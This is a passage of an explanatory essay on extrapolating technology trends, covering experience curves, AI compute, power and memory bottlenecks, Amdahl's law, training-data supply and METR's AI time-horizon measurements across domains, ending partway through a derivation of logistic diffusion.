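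Farmer and Lafond also found that forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16. If trends often changed direction, forecasters would do better to ignore the older data, so this result supports Magee's view that rates of improvement are fairly stable. However, the forecasts tended to be too optimistic at horizons beyond 11 years. Few technologies have records long enough to test this, but progress would be slower than forecast if S-curves flattened before successor technologies took over.

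The choice of technologies also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose improvement over the full record was not statistically significant, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster could not have known in advance which technologies to leave out. The error ranges therefore apply to technologies that end up improving, which a new technology may not do.

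### Does it help to know how much people will produce?

In a random walk with drift, costs fall simply because time passes. Wright's law instead ties costs to cumulative production, which might seem a better basis for a forecast. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two by writing Wright's law in a similar form:

change in log cost = ω × change in log cumulative production + random shock,

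where ω measures how strongly experience lowers cost. They then used both rules to forecast the costs of 51 technologies up to 20 years ahead, each time from six years of data.

Lafond and colleagues' test gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying it with actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than the exponential in time. Most of the difference came at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one rule was wrong, the other tended to be wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

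When Nagy and colleagues tested several such rules, errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. A more complicated rule that combined time and production fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so poor and inconsistent that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

The two rules perform similarly because cumulative production usually grows exponentially and very smoothly. If annual production grows at an average rate g, and that growth has a standard deviation of σ, Lafond and colleagues calculate that the growth of cumulative production has a standard deviation of only about σ × √tanh(g/2). With average growth of 10% a year and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the result is about 2 points. A good or bad year hardly changes the total ever made, so cumulative production grows at a nearly constant rate.

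The two rules give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes permanently. In Lafond and colleagues' data, cumulative production of solar modules grew by 37% a year, and each doubling made modules 23% cheaper. If production continued to grow at that rate, both rules would forecast a fall in cost of about 70% over ten years. If growth in cumulative production slowed to 10% a year, Wright's law would forecast a fall of only about 30%, while the exponential in time would still forecast about 70%.

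This difference matters for long extrapolations because markets eventually fill up. If experience causes costs to fall, a saturated market will slow technical progress, and a government could speed it up by buying more. If costs fall for other reasons, neither effect would follow.

### What an extrapolation of AI computing assumes

Epoch AI thinks the trends in AI computing will probably continue through 2030. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year for another four years, it would increase 625-fold. The data behind such extrapolations start in 2020 for training compute and in 2023 for performance per dollar, so they cover a much shorter period than the data for transistors.

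Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on costs, so it applies to training compute only by analogy. With about six yearly changes, error in the estimated trend would contribute 100/6, or about 17, to the bracket for a ten-year forecast. Future shocks would contribute 10, so most of the uncertainty would come from error in the estimated trend. For performance per dollar, a three-year record is too short to use the formula, because the correction (m − 1)/(m − 3) requires more than three yearly changes.

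Extending the curve also requires more spending. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 billion would cost $150 billion four years later. If spending stopped growing and performance per dollar continued to rise by 49% a year, training compute would grow about fivefold over the four years instead of 625-fold. In 2025, spending on AI chips still grew by 56%, but much more slowly than the year before.

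Power is a harder limit. The capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew about threefold a year to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Five more years at that rate would bring it to about 460 gigawatts. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes, so OpenAI alone would need enough for 460 million, about three times as many as the country has. More efficient chips would let computing grow faster than power, but they could not keep capacity growing at this rate until 2030.

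Over shorter periods, the data centres under construction provide a check on the trend. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so any that open in late 2028 must be under construction by late 2026. In November 2026, the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, as it has since August 2024, it would reach 6 million by then. Hyperion would fall short of that, though another company may be planning a larger site.

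Chipmakers would also have to produce many more chips. If the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the value of the chips sold must grow by about 68% a year in constant dollars, or eightfold in four years. High-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to processors were in short supply in 2025, but these shortages seem more likely to delay growth than to cap it permanently, because manufacturers can expand production of both. Sales of computing power still grew quickly that year.

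Like Kurzweil's graph, the trend in performance per dollar depends on successors. If a new generation of chips arrives every two years, each has to provide about 2.2 times as much performance per dollar to sustain growth of 49% a year. Nvidia's Blackwell generation provided roughly that gain, after a period in which performance per dollar had hardly changed. Epoch AI expects the next generation, Rubin, to have 2.2 times as much capacity for running AI agents. That would sustain the trend only if Rubin chips cost no more than their predecessors and buyers received them in large numbers within two years. Only one large gain is on record, so it is too early to tell whether gains of that size are normal.

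## What happens when capacities that depend on each other grow at different speeds?

An AI data centre needs chips that calculate, memory that supplies the chips with data, and electricity to run both. All three have grown exponentially in recent years, but at different rates, and faster chips are of little use if the data arrives too late. The bottleneck can therefore shift from one to another even if all three keep growing steadily.

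Suppose a job takes 100 hours: 90 for calculation, 9 for moving data and 1 for staff to check the results. Calculation doubles in speed every year, data movement every three years and checking every twelve years.

| Year | Calculation (hours) | Moving data (hours) | Checking (hours) | Whole job (hours) | Longest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 100 | Calculation |
| 5 | 2.81 | 2.83 | 0.75 | 6.39 | Calculation and moving data, about equally |
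| 10 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 1.54 | Moving data |
| 15 | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.70 | Checking |

Each step speeds up at a constant rate for the whole 15 years. But the job becomes 16 times faster in the first five years, about 4 times faster in the next five and only 2.2 times faster in the last five. In the long run, the job speeds up only as fast as checking does, at 6% a year. All three steps grow exponentially at the same time, but because their rates differ, the bottleneck moves from one step to another.

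### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967, Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers at IBM, considered the case in which one part of a job doesn't speed up at all. Let a be the time for the serial part, whose steps must run one after another, and b the time for the part that several processors can share. One processor takes a + b. With n processors, the serial part still takes a, but the rest takes only b/n, so the job runs faster by a factor of

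S = (a + b) / (a + b/n).

If p = a/(a + b) is the serial share of the original job, dividing the top and bottom by a + b gives Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/n).

As n grows, (1 − p)/n shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/p. A ten-hour job that is 10% serial has one hour of serial work and nine hours that processors can share. It takes 1.9 hours on 10 processors, 1.09 hours on 100 and 1.009 hours on 1,000. However many processors it uses, the job takes at least an hour, so it can never run more than ten times faster. If a company starts with one processor and doubles the number every year, the job speeds up by 82% in the first year and by less than 1% in the tenth.

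The computer scientist John Gustafson replied that larger data sets supply more parallel work. His calculation fixes the time instead of the job. In the same ten hours, n processors can complete the serial hour plus 9n hours' worth of shared work, so the amount of work grows by a factor of

p + (1 − p) × n.

With 1,000 processors, the speedup is about 900. Amdahl's law gives the same speedup for the larger job, because only one of its 9,001 hours of work, about 0.01%, is serial.

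Amdahl's law applies when the job is fixed and someone is waiting for it, as when a bank must finish its nightly accounts before it opens. Gustafson's law applies when users would rather do more in the same time, for instance by searching a larger collection of photographs. It assumes that more data is available and useful, and that the serial part of the work doesn't grow with the data.

A chatbot's language model typically produces each word of an answer only after the previous one, so extra processors can speed up a single answer only to a limited extent. But answers to different users don't depend on each other, so a company with enough users can keep many more processors busy.

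### The gap between processors and memory

Even a perfectly parallel program slows down if its data doesn't arrive in time. In 1995, William Wulf and Sally McKee called this problem the "memory wall". Suppose a processor handles one item per cycle and finds 80% of the items in its cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. The other 20% come from main memory. If each of those takes more than five cycles to fetch, fetching takes more than one cycle per item on average. The processor then has to wait for memory, so a faster processor wouldn't speed up the program.

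*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that the peak speed of server hardware had tripled every two years (73% a year) for two decades. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data memory can deliver per second, grew 1.6-fold every two years (26% a year), and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 1.4-fold (18% a year). Over the 20 years, computing speed grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold.

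Other estimates show a smaller gap. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the speed of Nvidia's chips at 64-bit arithmetic grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 (55% a year), while their bandwidth grew 17-fold (33% a year). Epoch AI's older analysis of AI hardware gives doubling times of 2.3 years for computing speed and 4.1 years for bandwidth, or 35% and 18% a year. Over ten years, the ratio of computing speed to bandwidth grows 23-fold at Gholami and colleagues' rates, 4.7-fold at Ma and Patterson's and 3.8-fold at Epoch AI's. Number formats probably explain part of the difference. Gholami and colleagues credit the switch to 16-bit numbers with a more than tenfold gain in computing speed, whereas Ma and Patterson compare chips at a fixed precision.

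Even the smaller gaps can change what limits a job. Suppose a job initially needs 100 seconds of calculation and 50 seconds of fetching data. The chip does both at once, so the job takes as long as the slower of the two. The table applies Ma and Patterson's growth rates to this job.

| Year | Calculation | Fetching data | Limiting part | Share of time the processor is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
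| 0 | 100 seconds | 50 seconds | Processor | 100% |
| 3 | 27 seconds | 21 seconds | Processor | 100% |
| 6 | 7.2 seconds | 9.1 seconds | Memory | 79% |
| 10 | 1.25 seconds | 2.9 seconds | Memory | 43% |

Memory becomes the bottleneck after four and a half years. After ten years the processor is 80 times faster, but the job runs only 34 times faster.

The date when a job reaches the memory limit depends on its arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs per byte of data it fetches. Even on identical chips, a job with twice the intensity would reach the limit four and a half years later.

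Language models first process the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generate the answer one token at a time (decode). Ma and Patterson describe prefill as often limited by computing and decode as limited by memory. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that the language model Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill.

Gholami and colleagues tested the effect by running two older models on an Intel processor. BERT-Base processes all the tokens of a text together, while GPT-2 generates them one by one. The two models are nearly the same size and need about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to fetch far more data.

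*MLSYSIM* (2026), which calculates how AI hardware should perform, gives a similar result for Llama-3 8B, a small language model, running on one chip. Increasing memory bandwidth by 10% would reduce the time per token by 8.8%, close to the 9.1% expected if fetching data took all the time, while increasing computing speed by 10% would not reduce it.

This is because the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for every token. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so producing a token every 50 milliseconds requires reading 2,800 gigabytes per second, 1.4 times what Nvidia's A100 chip can deliver. The GPT-2 and Llama-3 results are for one request at a time. If a company processes many users' requests together, the chip can read the weights once for all of them, and memory becomes less of a limit.

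### What the figures for 2026 show

The total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 appears to have grown faster than their computing capacity, although these chip-level rates suggest that memory should be falling further behind. Epoch AI estimates that bandwidth has grown 4.1-fold a year, to 70 million terabytes per second, and computing capacity 3.3-fold a year.

The growth figures for computing and bandwidth both include the surge of 2023, unlike the 2.5-fold growth in sales since 2024. The difference between the two figures may be small, because the 90% interval for computing extends to 4.1 and the range for bandwidth starts at 4.0. Epoch AI's range for bandwidth covers only uncertainty about which versions of each chip companies sold, so the full uncertainty is larger.

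The total can outpace the chip-level trend because it depends on which chips people buy. For example, Nvidia's H200 has 76% more memory than the H100, and many buyers switched to it in late 2024. Bandwidth can also grow faster and still fall short of demand. Demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, exceeded supply and pushed up prices in early 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

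Costs provide further evidence that memory is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15% and the processor's stayed at 13 to 14%. Memory's rise is probably real but not certain. If only the cost of memory is in doubt, its share was 48 to 56% in early 2024 and 60 to 67% in late 2025. If the costs of all components are wrong in the least favourable directions, these ranges widen to 42 to 62% and 54 to 73%, which overlap.

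Memory's share can rise because memory costs more or because each chip has more of it, and both happened. Ma and Patterson found that HBM became 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary computer memory had been getting cheaper. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200.

Amdahl's law applies to costs as well as time. If memory is 63% of the cost and its price stays the same, making every other component free would let the same budget buy only 1.6 times as many chips (1/0.63). When memory was 52% of the cost, the maximum was 1.9 times. These limits cover only chip components, since Epoch AI's cost estimates leave out networking, cooling, power supply and buildings.

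Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity for a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, while the record computing capacity has doubled every seven months. At these rates, power grows by a factor of 2.3 a year and computing by 3.3, so computing per watt at the record sites would have grown by about 43% a year.

Over a longer period, 2019 to 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months and their power needs doubled every year. This implies that computing per watt grew only 26% a year, the same rate as in Epoch AI's older analysis of individual chips. The newer gap may be wider because chips have recently become more efficient, or because two years is too short to measure it well.

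Epoch AI's computing trend is based on ten observations. When Epoch AI varied these within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, and the low end equals the growth in power. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates computing from the power capacity and the efficiency of the chips it expects the owner to use, so the gap between growth in computing and growth in power partly reflects its assumptions about chips.

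The records for power and computing can also belong to different sites. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had the most power in November, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, which led in computing, had about 946 megawatts.

The gap does not show that power is running short. A slower-growing input becomes a bottleneck only if demand for it grows faster than supply, and newer chips use less power per calculation. To find out whether power limits computing, researchers would have to look for chips that sit unused because their owners cannot get electricity.

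### Is there enough text to train on?

The supply of text for training language models is also growing much more slowly than the computing used to train them. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites growth of 3% a year for text on the web and fourfold a year for the computing used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes web data as growing roughly linearly, based on figures from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It adds that some kinds of text are especially scarce, including good code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English.

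Demand for text grows more slowly than computing, however. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), when text is plentiful, developers get the most from their computing by enlarging the model and the amount of text together. The computing required is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so quadrupling it calls for doubling both. As computing quadruples each year, demand for text therefore doubles, while supply grows by 3%.

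If the usable supply is now R times what a developer needs, demand catches up after ln R / ln(2/1.03) years, which is 3.5 years if R is 10 and 6.9 years if R is 100. A tenfold error in the estimate of how much text exists therefore moves the date by only 3.5 years.

Developers can delay the shortage by using the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* cites an experiment in which up to four passes over the data worked almost as well as the same amount of new text, but the benefit of further passes shrank quickly. At these growth rates, a fourfold gain delays the shortage by about two years.

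*Pre-training under infinite compute* tested what else developers could do if text were scarce and computing unlimited. It compared two methods of training models on only 200 million tokens of web text: a standard one, which already repeats the data and enlarges the model, and an improved one. It estimated that the improved method needed 5.17 times less data to reach the same result, which would give developers another two and a half years. The gains also appeared with larger amounts of text, but 200 million tokens is tiny compared with the data for a leading model, so the factor may differ at full scale.

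Better use of text could therefore postpone the shortage by several years, but each improvement helps only once. To match demand that doubles every year, researchers would have to find another of similar size about every two years. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* concludes that data, not computing, will be the limit in the long run, because companies can always add chips or train for longer. That is plausible for human-written text, but the paper assumes that computing is effectively unlimited, and the shortage of memory suggests that it is not.

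### When money moves to the bottleneck

A bottleneck also gives companies a reason to spend money on removing it. Denning and Lewis argue that whole computers kept improving, even though they depend on many technologies besides the processor, because engineers spend much of their time finding the slowest part and speeding it up. As evidence, they cite Jonathan Koomey's data on computers from 1946 to 2009, in which both calculations per second and calculations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years. But these figures measure calculation, so they could keep rising while programs that depend on memory fell behind.

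Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a recent example. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging limited the production of AI chips, because the four largest American designers used nearly all the packaging output of TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity during 2025, and the shortage eased. Memory then became the bottleneck, and customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and machines at SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

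All three HBM suppliers were effectively sold out, which is stronger evidence of a shortage than the four designers' share of the world's HBM. That share jumped in early 2025 partly because American export controls had stopped most sales to China, which would have raised it even if HBM had been plentiful.

Designers can also change the chips. According to Ma and Patterson, the maximum bandwidth of one HBM stack rose from 307 gigabytes per second in Nvidia's Volta generation to 2,048 in Rubin, and the number of stacks per chip doubled from four to eight. A chip's maximum bandwidth therefore rose 13-fold, but the doubling of stacks came from spending more on memory, not from better memory.

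Ma and Patterson also propose stacking flash memory, the kind used in phones, in the same way. One stack would hold about 512 gigabytes instead of 48 and deliver data just as fast once a transfer had started. But each transfer would take much longer to start, and frequent writing would wear out the memory, so flash would suit a model's weights, which don't change while the model is in use.

Programmers can save memory by doing more computing. During training, a program normally stores intermediate results it will need later. Gholami and colleagues report that discarding many of these and recalculating them can cut this memory use up to fivefold with only 20% more computing. Storing each weight in as few as 4 bits also saves memory.

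These remedies can restore joint growth, but some take longer than others. A program can use fewer bits as soon as someone rewrites it, while a memory factory takes years to build. Epoch AI expects memory to remain short through 2027. It also expects advanced processor manufacturing to become a tighter limit over the next few years, as AI chips such as Rubin move to a newer process and take a larger share of its output. AI used only about 11% of advanced processor manufacturing capacity in 2024 and 2025, so AI chip designers could still get more by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers.

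## Do AI abilities that grow in parallel reach useful levels at the same time?

AI companies put much of their computing into general models, so the same model may write software, answer science questions and operate a computer. More computing tends to improve all these abilities, but they start from very different levels. In early 2025, the best models could do programming tasks that take a person more than an hour but often failed at two-minute tasks that involved clicking through menus.

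*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, puts abilities like these on a common scale called the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It therefore indicates how hard a task the AI can manage. The AI itself usually works several times faster than the person.

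### How long is the delay?

Suppose a model's horizon for programming doubles every T months. Its horizon for computer use doubles just as often but is G times shorter. To get to where programming is today, computer use has to double log₂(G) times, so it reaches any given level

D = T × log₂(G)

months after programming does. This is the formula from the example of the animation studio and the drug laboratory, with a gap between starting levels in place of a gap between thresholds. If G is 8 and T is four months, the delay is a year. It is a year for ten-minute tasks and also for ten-week tasks, because the threshold does not appear in the formula.

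The threshold matters once the doubling times differ. If the leading ability starts at H₁ and doubles every T₁ months, and the other starts at H₂ and doubles every T₂ months, the delay at threshold K is

D(K) = T₂ × log₂(K/H₂) − T₁ × log₂(K/H₁).

Each doubling of K adds T₂ − T₁ months to the delay. If the lagging ability grows faster, the delay shrinks instead, but catching up can take years. An ability that starts 50 times behind and doubles every three months takes 5.6 years to catch up with one that doubles every four months.

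### METR's comparison of domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared science questions, mathematics, programming, computer use, video and self-driving. The researchers ran almost no new tests. They took nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, that had published AI scores and some estimate of how long people need, and inferred the horizons from a curve. In their model, the probability that an AI succeeds is

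P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t))),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the AI's horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and c is the chance of guessing the right answer.

For tasks that can't be solved by guessing, c is zero. With a β of 0.6, the average for METR's own software tasks, an AI with a one-hour horizon completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 65% of half-hour tasks and 77% of 15-minute tasks. It would score 64% on a benchmark with equal numbers of all three. METR worked backwards from each published score to the horizon that would produce it. It also estimated β where scores were available for separate groups of tasks. On METR's own software tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method.

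The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics and programming, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, doubled only about every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain. METR left video out of the main comparison because a video's length had little effect on how difficult it was for the models.

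With a 50-fold gap and a doubling time of four months, the formula gives a delay of 4 × log₂(50), or about 23 months. METR describes computer use as "~2 years behind", but both numbers come from the same curves, so the match confirms only the arithmetic. The delay depends much more on the doubling time than on the exact size of the gap. With a four-month doubling time, a 40-fold gap gives a delay of 21 months and a 100-fold gap gives 27. A 50-fold gap gives a delay of 11 months if horizons double every two months, and 34 if they double every six.

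The table extends these trends from March 2025 to tasks of four and 40 hours, using an assumed starting horizon of 100 minutes for everything except computer use. For Tesla, the 100 minutes is a rough guess based on a preliminary version of the study, *Cross-domain time horizon*, which found Tesla's horizon similar to those for science and software.

| Domain | Horizon in March 2025 | Doubling time | Reaches 4 hours | Reaches 40 hours |
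|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 100 minutes | 3 months | July 2025 | May 2026 |
| Software | 100 minutes | 4 months | August 2025 | September 2026 |
| Science questions | 100 minutes | 2 to 6 months | Mid to late 2025 | Late 2025 to mid-2027 |
| Visual computer use | 2 minutes | 4 months | July 2027 | August 2028 |
| Tesla self-driving | 100 minutes | 20 months | April 2027 | November 2032 |

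Computer use and self-driving would reach the four-hour threshold within a few months of each other, but they would reach 40 hours more than four years apart. The 50-fold gap in starting levels delays computer use by the same 23 months at every threshold, while Tesla's slower growth puts it further behind with each doubling.

Some of these dates have little practical meaning. The contest behind the mathematics figure gives students three hours for 15 questions, so it has no 40-hour problems. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which similarly extends METR's software trend to a 40-hour task, warns that such dates are not forecasts of when AI will replace a product.

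### How far to trust the comparison

Few of the benchmarks came with good measurements of human time. For one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions, and for one programming benchmark he used rough times from his own preparation for job interviews. METR's software data are better, but the horizon levels are still uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date when a horizon reaches a given length by about five months if horizons double every four months, and by two years if they double every 20 months.

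The growth rates for other domains are less certain. In the preliminary version of METR's study, Tesla improved sixfold in three years, doubling every 14 months. At that rate, Tesla would reach 40 hours in mid-2030 instead of late 2032. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures horizons when models answer without first writing out their reasoning, finds doubling times from 246 to 387 days across task categories. Ten doublings would take 6.7 years at the fastest of these rates and 10.6 years at the slowest, although the estimates for single categories are noisy.

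METR also expects benchmarks to be easier than real work. A benchmark needs tasks that are cheap to run and score, and developers can most easily train models on such tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites Jason Wei's proposed rule that the easier a task's result is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. AI may therefore be further behind in domains where checking results is slow or expensive, and those domains may also be less likely to have a benchmark.

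METR notes that its benchmarks cover few of the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months, a 1,000-fold gap would mean a delay of about 40 months. The study also had too few domains with short horizons to show whether such domains usually catch up. Whether they do matters for forecasts of output because the last tasks to be automated may hold back the rest.

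### Software since the study

METR's software measurements roughly followed the trend until they reached the limits of its tests. In January 2026, METR published a revised series, Time Horizon 1.1, based on 228 tasks. In that series, GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes, GPT-5 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. The trend in the table gives 400 minutes for November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. That is well within METR's range of 170 to 729 minutes for the model.

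The estimated doubling time depends on the year the data starts. It is 196 days for data starting in 2019, 131 days for 2023 and 89 days for 2024. At these rates, a 50-fold gap corresponds to a delay of three years, two years or 16 months. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake in the published values lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

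Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Software was projected to reach 40 hours in September 2026, which has now passed, but these tests could not show whether it did.

The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 AIs and found that tasks taking a person between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether tasks longer than those in METR's data include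 another range where difficulty barely rises with length, or one where it rises unusually fast.

### Computer use, robots and cars

Tests of computer use have become much longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has tasks that take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports a median human time of about 1.6 hours for its 108 tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that specialised phone agents can complete nearly all of the simpler, single-app tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark.

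OSWorld 2.0 can be used to check whether computer use is catching up with other AI abilities. If the horizon for computer use was two minutes in March 2025 and has doubled every four months, it will reach 1.6 hours in January 2027, and the best agents should then complete about half the tasks. If they complete half well before that date, computer use has grown faster than METR's trend.

Two things complicate this test. First, if computer use has a flat stretch like the one in software, its horizon could jump from two minutes to 30 and appear to catch up, then slow down again. Second, agents can now avoid much of what made the first version hard. In a sample of 550 failures on that version, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks. *LongHorizon-Harness* lets agents type commands as well as click, so part of its progress may come from moving the work into the domain where AI was already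 strong.

Robots have improved quickly from a low level. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine general-purpose AI models control a pair of real robotic arms in six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. Each model configuration had 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt. The best average score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, with a 95% interval of 36 to 60 days.

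The two doubling times measure different things, so the shorter one doesn't show faster progress than in software. A time horizon can grow without limit, but this score cannot exceed 100%. The best models reached 45 to 48%, so the score can double only about once more. The score also gives credit for partial progress, and the models rarely finished a whole task. When asked to stand two bottles upright, they managed one bottle in 6 of 180 attempts and never both.

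More actions would probably have helped the models finish, but robots often also need to be fast. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) tested tasks that a robot must complete before an opportunity passes. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0% in real time, while people controlling the robot scored 85.4%. The agent's score rose to 46.1% when the experimenters counted only a hundredth of its computing time, so much faster computing would help a great deal but still leave the agent far behind people.

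The time a person needs for a task may also be a poor measure of how hard it is for a robot. A person can pick up a thin-walled bowl in seconds, but several models in Leet and colleagues' study had trouble detecting whether they had grasped it. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics may need a different measure.

For cars, the result depends heavily on the company. METR's Tesla series, which ends in 2025, measures how far the software drives before a person takes over. Assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, a 40-hour horizon is about 2,300 miles between takeovers. *Cross-domain time horizon* mentions a claim of 17,000 miles for Waymo, which operates robotaxis. If Waymo counted takeovers the same way, it was already far past the 40-hour level that Tesla reaches in 2032 in the table. But Waymo did not publish the data METR needed, and how it defines a takeover is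 unclear. METR thought Waymo was probably well ahead, so the slow growth in the table may describe Tesla better than self-driving in general.

### When is an AI reliable enough to be useful?

A horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, but many users need it to succeed more often. In METR's model with a β of 0.6, tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time are about one-fifth as long as those it completes half the time. A user who needs 80% therefore waits another 2.3 doublings, or nine months at a four-month doubling time.

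In ordinary office work, the same improvement could take several years. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues asked experienced workers to judge AI answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from across the American economy. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Across the models tested, the success rate was 60%, and making a task ten times longer lowered it only to about 53%. If success had fallen as steeply with task length as METR found for software, the rate would have dropped to 17%.

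Because a task's length has so little effect on success here, a small rise in the success rate greatly increases the length of task an AI can do at a given success rate. Mertens and colleagues find that this length doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimates for software. Yet the failure rate halves only every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so raising the success rate from 50% to 80% would take about three to four years. Two domains where this length doubles equally fast can therefore become reliable at very different speeds.

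Success rates also varied by type of job, from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. If failure rates fell equally fast in both, legal work would be about one and a half to two years behind. Mertens and colleagues included only tasks that GPT-4 had judged suitable for AI help, so their sample lacks tasks where AI is of little use.

Software work also includes tasks that are hard to check. In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. The models produced no useful tests, in the view of METR's staff, when asked to design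 new ones for AI, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than on benchmarks. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. The horizons on real work may be shorter partly because real work often depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project, while METR's tasks come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success.

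The difference in growth rates matters more for the delay. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also studied progress inside Anthropic and found that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that it may overstate the real improvement. If the length of checkable tasks that models can do began doubling every two months instead of every four, while the length of tasks that need judgment kept doubling every four, each doubling of the task length a user needs would add two months to the delay for judgment tasks.

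## Do industries take up computing and AI together or one after another?

An AI model that does a job reliably affects an industry only once people there start using it. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms, industries or people its diffusion. Because diffusion takes time, industries may start using a technology years apart even if they could all buy it on the same day.

### How adoption spreads

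In the simplest model, firms adopt a technology after seeing others use it. Suppose N firms could use a new program and n of them already do. Each user would win over r other firms a year if none of them had the program yet. But a share n/N already have it, so only 1 − n/N of these contacts can produce a new user. The number of users therefore grows at the rate

dn/dt = r × n × (1 − n/N).

If s = n/N is the share of firms that have adopted, this becomes ds/dt = r × s × (1 − s). Dividing both sides by s × (1 − s) and integrating gives

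ln(s / (1 − s)) = r × (t − t₀),

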